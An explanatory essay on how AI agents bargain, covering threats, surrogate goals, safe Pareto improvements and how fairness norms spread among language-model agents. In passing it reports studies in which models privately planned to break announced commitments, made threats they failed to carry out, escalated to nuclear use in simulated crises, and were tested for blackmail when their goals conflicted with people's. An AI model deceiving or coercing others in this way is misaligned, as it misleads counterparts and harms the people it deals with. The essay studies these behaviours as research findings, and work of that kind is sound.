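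A bluffing seller in a price negotiation seldom has to back up the bluff, so we learn little from these experiments about whether models carry out threats that would also hurt themselves. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. Three leading models planned privately, announced an action, and then chose what to do, in six games of ten rounds each. The same model could keep all its announcements in one game and break nearly all of them in another. In the conditions with the most deception, the models had privately planned in advance to break more than 90 percent of the announcements they broke.

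Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not. This matters for threats because a commitment works only if the other side recognises it. If one agent means "this is my final offer" literally and the other takes it as an opening move, they may lose a deal that both wanted.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, recorded AI models' threats and the actions that followed in simulated crises rather than commercial negotiations. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. On each turn, both sides declared an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the declaration. GPT-5.2's and Claude's actions matched their declarations about three quarters of the time, and Gemini's only half the time.

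The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of them, and otherwise kept going or escalated. Some of those who de-escalated might have done so anyway, so the threats' actual effect may be smaller. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to act on them, while Claude made 34 and followed through more consistently. Payne reports that opponents learned to take Claude's warnings seriously and to discount GPT-5.2's, but they de-escalated at almost the same rate, after 29 percent of Claude's threats and 27 percent of GPT-5.2's.

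No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. Two copies of Claude, both with a reputation for meaning what they said, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn when they played each other. Two copies of GPT-5.2 were just as credible but played all 40 turns without a decisive result, so credible threats don't have to end in disaster. The outcome also depends on what each side is credibly committed to, and GPT-5.2 had mostly shown restraint.

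GPT-5.2 lost that restraint when a crisis had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not be the only cause. But many commercial negotiations have deadlines too, and a test without one might not show how an agent behaves in the last round.

These results probably overstate how readily a commercial agent would harm its opponent. Payne gave the leaders personalities, including a reputation for unpredictability, and the models were playing for territory in a conflict they could not leave. A purchasing agent can usually find another supplier, and the firm that owns it can be sued.

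Outside bargaining, safety researchers test whether models use coercion when their goals conflict with those of the people around them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), for example, checks for blackmail by looking for a conditional threat made directly to the victim.

Much less is known about models as targets. In preliminary tests, Oesterheld and colleagues found that some models seemed never to give in to threats. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to harmful ones. One example of a pointless threat is to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas unless the target suspends a campaign. The researchers suspect these models give in because, in the text they learn from, people who make odd threats usually have a reason to think they will work. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be harder to fool, but any agent that yields to such threats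 encourages others to make more of them.

### Making failed threats less harmful

Two sides that can't be sure of deterring each other can still try to limit the damage when a threat fails. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives an agent so that others will threaten something harmless. Bob could make his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on advertisements against him. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. The table continues the earlier example.

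| Outcome | Alice's gain | Bob's loss if she threatens advertisements | Bob's loss if she threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's agent yields | $300 | $400 | $400 |
| Bob's agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat | −$100 | $500 | $0 |
| Average if the agent yields half the time | $100 | $450 | $200 |

Alice does equally well with either threat, so she has no reason to oppose the arrangement, though she would have reason to oppose a rule against yielding. Bob does better in the new column than in the old one whenever his agent refuses, and never does worse, so he doesn't need to estimate how likely a refusal is.

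This makes the surrogate goal a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the game that leaves every side at least as well off, however the original game would have ended. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) uses the game of Chicken, where two players each hope the other will give way, to explain why this is useful. Whether they should play Chicken or take $5 each depends on how Chicken would end, which may be impossible to predict. With a safe Pareto improvement, they don't need to predict it.

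Surrogate goals work only under demanding conditions. Alice has to believe that Bob's agent really cares about burnt money, and the agent has to yield equally often to the harmless threat of burning money and the harmful threat of advertisements. If it yields less to the harmless threat, Alice will go back to the harmful one. If it yields equally to both, she has no reason to prefer either, so Bob may want his agent to yield slightly less to threats of advertisements. But this could leave him worse off if Alice ignores the surrogate goal altogether.

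The two threats must also have the same downsides for Alice. Spreading rumours could get her sued, while burning her own money probably wouldn't. If the harmless threat is safer for her to make, Bob may face more threats than before, and he still loses $400 each time his agent yields.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios that each came with an ordinary threat, a threat to burn money (the surrogate threat) and a pointless threat. Explaining the goal in a prompt worked badly. Two other methods made responses to the surrogate threat closely match the model's usual responses to the ordinary one. The first was training GPT-3.5 on examples. The second was splitting the task into three separate requests, one to detect a surrogate threat, one to translate it into the ordinary threat and one to respond to the translation. The model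 making the final decision therefore never saw that the actual threat was harmless.

The researchers also checked whether the models started trying to save money from burning when nobody had made a threat. The three-step method changed behaviour in these cases by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained model. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to do the translation, so only 55 of the 101 scenarios had usable answers.

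The experiment shows that a model can treat the two threats alike when its only choices are to yield or refuse. It doesn't test whether the surrogate goal is credible, because no opponent had to decide whether to believe in it. Real targets can also negotiate, call the police or run their own advertisements, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent responses to a threat to burn money would be.

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement deals with clashing demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) proposes adding a "renegotiation" step to bargaining between programs. If the programs' usual demands would lead to a breakdown, both switch to an outcome that is better for each. In the earlier game where both sides try to commit to $80, suppose that when both commitments hold, the sides settle for $30 each after a costly delay.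 Each side's average payoff then rises from $37.50 to $45.

Renegotiation is guaranteed to improve the outcome only if the original demands stay the same, and it may encourage larger demands by reducing the loss when they conflict. Suppose each side can try to commit to $70 instead of $80. Without renegotiation, a side that expects the other to try earns an average of $40 by holding back and $37.50 by trying too. If only one side tries, no talks fail and the two share the full $100. With renegotiation, trying too earns an average of $45, so both sides try and their average total falls to $90.

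Safe improvements also depend on how agents treat similar games. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), which studies commitments that others can verify only afterwards, assumes that players behave the same way in two games with the same structure. This is doubtful for language models, because small changes in wording or in the number of turns have changed what they offer and refuse. Before relying on a surrogate goal, a firm would need to check that its agent, and the agents likely to threaten it, behave the same way in the game with that goal as in the original.

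## Which norms will hold when agents bargain for people and with each other?

Many ways of dividing a surplus are stable once both sides expect them, so skill alone doesn't determine which split two agents will reach. If everyone in a market expects the seller to get 60 percent of the surplus, a buyer who holds out for half loses deals, and a seller who asks for only half gives up money. Even capable agents may fail to reach a deal if they expect different splits.

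### Splitting 100 tokens

Suppose A and B can share 100 tokens if they agree on a split, and get nothing if they don't. Each token is worth $1 to A and $2 to B, and both know this.

| Rule | Tokens for A | A's money | B's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money | about 67 | $67 | $67 |
| Equal tokens | 50 | $50 | $100 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 50 | $50 | $100 |
| Largest total | 0 | $0 | $200 |

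The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If A gets x tokens, the product is x × 2(100 − x), which is largest when x is 50. B's higher value per token doesn't affect the split, because it doubles the product whatever x is. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions: neither side can gain more without the other gaining less, sides in identical positions gain equally, removing an option that wasn't chosen doesn't change the outcome, and the outcome doesn't depend on the units that measure each side's gains. The equal-money rule breaks the last condition, because it compares A's dollars with B's.

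If A's agent demands 67 tokens and B's agent demands 50, the demands total 117 and there is no deal. Either agent's rule would have given A at least $50 and B at least $67.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call this problem normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. It arises when principals train their agents separately and the agents then follow different principles for choosing among deals that would benefit both sides. This differs from greed because a reasonable person could defend A's agent demanding either 67 or 50 tokens, whereas no impartial rule would support a demand for 95.

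Stastny and colleagues tested how much damage such disagreements do by training simple reinforcement learning agents to cooperate and then pairing agents from separate training runs. When a game had one obvious way to cooperate, these pairs usually managed it. In games with several defensible outcomes, they did slightly worse if both agents had learned to maximise the same measure of welfare, and much worse if one maximised the total gain and the other also took inequality into account. In a coin-collecting game, some agents punished their partners for following a different norm, as if it were cheating. The agents couldn't talk, so the experiment doesn't show whether language models would reach an agreement by talking.

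When people know how much money each side would get, they tend to split it equally. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes an experiment by Nydegger and Owen in which pairs of students divided 60 poker chips, worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other. All ten pairs gave the first player 40 chips and the second 20, so each got 40 cents. They bargained face to face, which may have made an unequal result awkward.

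In an experiment published in 1979, Roth and Malouf had people bargain anonymously through computer terminals over lottery tickets. Someone with 40 percent of the tickets had a 40 percent chance of winning their own prize, which was $1.25 for one player and $3.75 for the other. When both players knew both prizes, the one with the smaller prize got an average of 35 percentage points more of the tickets. A gap of 50 points would have equalised their expected winnings. When each player knew only their own prize, the average gap was close to zero. Only 11 pairs played with full information and 8 without it, so these gaps are rough estimates.

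The split that people treated as fair thus depended on what they could see. AI agents seldom know what a deal is worth to the other side, so even if they copied the human norm perfectly, they would probably divide whatever they can count, as people did when they swapped coloured chips one for one.

### How a population settles on one split

In Young's 1993 model, a population can arrive at a single split without anyone choosing it. In each round, one member from each of two groups demands some number of the 100 tokens, and both get what they asked for if their demands add up to 100 or less. Before making a demand, each player looks at a sample of the other group's recent demands and picks the demand that would do best against it. Occasionally a player makes a random demand instead.

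Precedents reinforce themselves. If recent A players have asked for 67 tokens, a B player does best to ask for 33, and once B players ask for 33, the next A player does best to ask for 67. A population could stay at 67–33, 50–50 or almost any other split for a long time.

Random demands eventually upset these customs, but some customs are easier to upset than others. Suppose the As usually get 67 tokens, and a fraction p of the Bs in an A's sample asked for 34 instead of 33. Asking for 67 would earn the A an average of 67(1 − p) tokens, while asking for 66 would earn 66 for certain. The A lowers its demand once p is more than 1/67, or about 1.5 percent. Similarly, a B who usually gets 33 tokens lowers its demand only once more than 1/33 of the As in its sample, or about 3 percent, asked for 68 instead of 67.

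The side with more tokens therefore gives way more easily, which pushes the population towards 50–50. At 50–50, each side keeps demanding half until 2 percent of the other side's demands are too high. If random demands are rare, the population spends most of its time at the custom that is hardest to upset. Here that is an equal split of the tokens, which is the Nash bargaining solution. The Bs' tokens are worth twice as much, but no agent in the model knows this or takes it into account.

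In the model, the side that looks up more precedents gets a larger share because a few odd demands are less likely to sway it. If this holds in real markets, an agent with records of thousands of deals would have an advantage over a person who remembers five, even if the agent is no better at negotiating.

The prediction also depends on how people depart from the custom. In Young's model, they do so at random. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* considers people who mostly depart from it in their own favour, or who avoid departures that would lose them a lot. It also reports an experiment with people, and concludes that the egalitarian solution is the most likely long-run norm of the four it compares. In the token game, that solution would give A 67 tokens. The players didn't know what their potential opponents could earn, so they can't have been applying a norm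 of equal money.

Copies of a language model may also all depart from a custom at the same time. Suppose one model handles 2 percent of the Bs' deals, and an update changes its demand to 34 tokens. The model's share of deals is above the 1.5 percent needed to make the As give way, so one company's update could move the whole market. Among people, who make their mistakes independently, the same shift might take a very long time.

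### What agents settle on among themselves

Groups of language models form conventions. In an experiment published by Ashery and colleagues in 2025, agents met in pairs, each chose a name from a short list, and both were rewarded if the names matched. Whole populations came to use the same name, although each agent had a record of only its own recent meetings. A large enough minority of agents that always used a different name could overturn the convention.

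*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a later, even simpler experiment by De Marzo and colleagues. Every agent started with one of two meaningless options. The researchers then showed one agent at a time what all the others had chosen and asked it to choose again. The agents got no reward for agreeing and had no memory of earlier rounds, and their instructions didn't mention following the majority. Most of the ten models still tended to pick the more popular option, so a small lead could grow until every agent had made the same choice.

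De Marzo and colleagues measured how strongly each model tended to follow the majority, and used this to estimate the largest group that could reach a consensus. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached a consensus even with 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. More capable models could generally reach a consensus in larger groups, so current models, which are several generations newer, may have no practical limit.

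The agents in both experiments had no reason to prefer one option to the other. Bargainers do, since A would rather have 67 tokens than 50, and an agent acting in its principal's financial interest should resist a majority that favours the other side. The results are therefore better evidence about how quickly a convention could spread than about which one would win. If models also copy the majority when bargaining, a split with an early lead could become the convention even if hardly anybody would have chosen it. De Marzo warns that groups of well-behaved agents can end up in "collectively misaligned states purely through conformity".

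It also matters which agents people choose to send. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 workshop paper by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, treats this choice as a game of its own, or "meta-game". The researchers had language models negotiate over items that each side values differently, estimated how well the models did against one another, and looked for mixtures of models that form a Nash equilibrium.

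An invented example shows why such a mixture needn't be fair or efficient. Two principals are dividing $100, and each can send a mild agent or a tough one. Two tough agents often fail to agree. The table shows what a principal earns on average.

| | Other side sends a mild agent | Other side sends a tough agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a mild agent | $50 | $30 |
| Sends a tough agent | $70 | $20 |

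A tough agent earns more than a mild one when everyone else sends mild agents, but less when everyone else sends tough ones. The population is stable when two thirds of the agents are tough. Both kinds then earn about $37, although everyone would get $50 if all the agents were mild. A tough agent would rank first in a tournament of mostly mild entrants but last in one full of tough agents.

A few companies' models may end up doing most of the bargaining, but in one-off games this wouldn't reduce the number of possible norms. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) studies populations in which several language models give the players their instructions, and proves that the possible overall equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game. So if 67–33 and 50–50 splits were both possible when people bargained for themselves, both remain possible when three companies' models bargain for them.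 The proof doesn't cover repeated play, where a company could give up some deals now to establish a custom that benefits its users later.

Better models won't necessarily converge on fair splits either. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports on more than 5,000 negotiations among more than 30 models. More capable models increased the joint gain, but they also took more from weaker opponents. Differences in capability mattered less when the agents were negotiating a treaty than when they were dividing items or a shared budget. If one side usually has the stronger model, very unequal splits may become the custom that both sides expect.

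### What people expect of an agent

Agents will often bargain with people, who have their own expectations. Niszczota and Antoniou surveyed people about the eleven possible splits of £10 in the dictator game. Respondents preferred an equal split from both models and people, but they rated eight of the splits as less appropriate when a model made them on somebody's behalf than when a person did. These eight included every split that favoured the person the model was acting for.

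Niszczota and Antoniou take this to mean that people expect a model to be more generous than a person when it alone decides. The ratings only partly support this. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rating of a £1 gift fell by 0.13 when a model made it, that of a £4 gift by 0.21 and that of an equal split by 0.20. If people were mainly demanding more generosity, the rating of the equal split should have fallen less than those of the stingy splits. Many people may simply dislike leaving such a decision to a machine. However, the stingiest splits already had low ratings, so their ratings had less room to fall. The differences are also small, since neighbouring answers on the scale were 0.67 apart.

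In the ultimatum game, people thought it more appropriate to refuse a generous offer from a model than the same offer from a person, but this wasn't true of low offers. For an offer of 8 out of 10, the appropriateness rating of a refusal was 0.15 higher when the offer came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people don't want a model to give away its principal's money. If so, the hyper-fair offers that some models make break a norm, even though they benefit the person who receives them. But some raters may have suspected a mistake or a trick, and the survey can't distinguish these reasons.

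People don't always act on what they consider appropriate. Niszczota and Antoniou cite two 2025 experiments in which people played against AI. Dvorak and colleagues found that responders demanded more when a language model made the offer. Borthakur and colleagues found that people refused low offers from an AI more often than low offers from a person, and refused high ones less often. Both results conflict with the survey. The finding on low offers also conflicts with an older experiment by Sanfey and colleagues, in which people refused low offers less often when they came from a computer. People may have become less forgiving because they now see a company or another person behind the machine, but the experiments also differ in other ways. The 2025 experiments involved real decisions, so they are a better guide than the survey for a firm that wants to know whether its agent's low offers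 will fail. They suggest that the firm should expect more refusals than a person would get for the same offers.

The survey covered only the UK and the US, so a firm shouldn't assume people elsewhere would give the same answers.

People may also try to shape the machines' norms. Treiman and colleagues found in 2024 that people playing the ultimatum game turned down more unfair offers when they knew their behaviour would train an AI. A developer who collects such games as training data would therefore learn how people want a machine to be treated, or what they want to teach it, and could mistake this for how they normally bargain. Such data might help in building an agent that people accept, but would be a problem for predicting how people bargain.

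### What developers choose

A developer can also write norms into its agents directly. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a fair outcome. A summary of the report by 凤凰网 said the company was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with one another. The report relies on unnamed people who know of the work, and Anthropic declined to comment, so it doesn't show what the company will decide.

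One of these questions is how to balance loyalty to the client with fairness to the other side. Suppose A's agent learns that B's agent would accept 33 tokens but considers 50 each fair. If A's agent asks for 50 instead of 67, it gives up 17 tokens its client could have had, for the sake of a principle the client may not share. Lawyers mostly avoid this dilemma because their professional rules restrict how they may negotiate, for instance by forbidding false statements, and leave the split to the two sides. An agent that followed these rules could still press for 67, but it couldn't invent a rival offer to get it.

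Anthropic has also considered having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish article about the same report, compares this to a power of attorney. Such a document could settle the dilemma in advance by letting the user decide how much to give up for fairness. But it would bind the agent only if the software enforced it, and few people would know what to write about situations they haven't imagined.

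Another question is how wary an agent should be of other agents. A trusting agent may reveal its client's limit to anyone who asks, as some did in the MIT competition. An overly suspicious agent may treat an honest difference over fairness as a trick, much as the coin-collecting agents treated another norm as cheating and punished it. Anthropic reportedly wants its agents to be sceptical without being paranoid. It is also considering how often an agent should consult its client during a negotiation. Frequent check-ins would catch misunderstandings but take up the time the client hoped to save.

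Rules for human agents could be a model for AI agents. Colliander reports that the researchers behind Project Swap pointed to stockbrokers in the United States, who must seek the best available price and pass licensing exams. The researchers suggested that AI agents might need a similar certificate and a test of whether the agent has understood its client. A test of understanding is probably easier to design than a test of fairness, because the client can say whether the agent got their preferences right.

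A developer that makes its agents fair may lose customers to one that doesn't. In the meta-game example, a principal surrounded by mild agents earns $20 more by sending a tough one. The advantage may be smaller in practice. In Project Swap, telling agents to be ruthless improved their results by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a sixth of the gain from using a stronger model. But those agents were trading books on behalf of colleagues, and ruthlessness could help more when strangers bargain over money.

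### Copying human norms or designing new ones

The best argument for copying human norms is that people already hold them. If an agent offers a person half of a known surplus, the person will expect that offer, and people in many cultures would see it as fair. People would have to come to see a new rule as fair, and they might refuse deals under it until they did.

But "human norms" is too vague an instruction for a developer, because norms vary between societies and even depend on what the bargainers know about each other's gains. Some human norms also fit agents badly. Refusing large gifts makes sense where accepting one creates an obligation to the giver, but an agent that handles a single purchase takes on no such obligation.

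A designed rule can be exact and the same for everyone. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) raises the possibility of training models to imitate the Nash bargaining solution when two sides bargain, for example over a meeting time. If all agents did this and had the same information, A and B would both ask for 50 tokens and always reach a deal.

Whether they should ask for 50 is a moral question that can't be settled by mathematics. Nash required that the outcome not depend on the units used to measure each side's gains, which is sensible if nobody can compare how much two people value something. But people can easily compare amounts of money, and all ten pairs in the poker chip experiment did. A developer who chose Nash's rule would be overriding the judgment of people like them, and B would get twice as much money as A only because B had a better exchange rate.

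An exact rule also lets each side work out which lies will benefit it. Under the equal-money rule, if B claims that a token is worth only $1 to it, it gets 50 tokens instead of 33, and its real gain rises from $67 to $100. The same lie doesn't help B under the Nash solution, which gives it 50 tokens either way. But if B falsely claims that it can get $40 elsewhere, Nash's rule subtracts that amount from B's gain before multiplying the two sides' gains. The product is now x × (2(100 − x) − 40), which is largest when A gets 40 tokens, so B gets 60. A designed norm therefore needs some way to check what each side says, or it will reward the side that lies more effectively.

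Stastny and colleagues propose agents that can follow more than one norm. Each agent starts with one norm and redraws from a list of norms it accepts if it sees that the other side is sincerely following a different one. Suppose A's and B's agents both accept equal money and equal tokens, start out disagreeing, and redraw at random. They have an even chance of matching each time they redraw, so after five redraws only one pair in 32 would still disagree. In the experiments, cooperation failed only when the two agents' lists had no norm in common.

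But flexible agents can be exploited. If B's agent accepts either rule and A's accepts only equal money, they will always agree on 67 tokens for A. Each principal therefore has a reason to have its agent accept fewer rules, and if both do this, the agents may again share no rule and fail to reach a deal. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off between avoiding failed deals and avoiding exploitation as fundamental.

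The case for copying the local norm is stronger when agents bargain with people, because people will judge the offer by that norm whatever the developer intended. When agents bargain with each other, there is more to gain from designing new norms, but rules of conduct look easier to agree on than one fair split for every deal. Developers with different ideas of fairness could all forbid forged offers, enforce their clients' limits outside the model, and have their agents announce which rules they accept.

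The developers could also agree on what happens when the rules conflict. If A's agent asks for 67 tokens and B's rule gives A 50, the agents could settle on the midpoint, about 58. To stop A's agent from asking for 90 just to raise the midpoint, the developers would have to count only demands that follow from some impartial rule. But the rule that maximises the total gives B all 100 tokens, and if B's agent may invoke it, the midpoint with A's demand for 67 drops to about 33. The developers would still have to decide which rules to allow, and A and B would want different ones.
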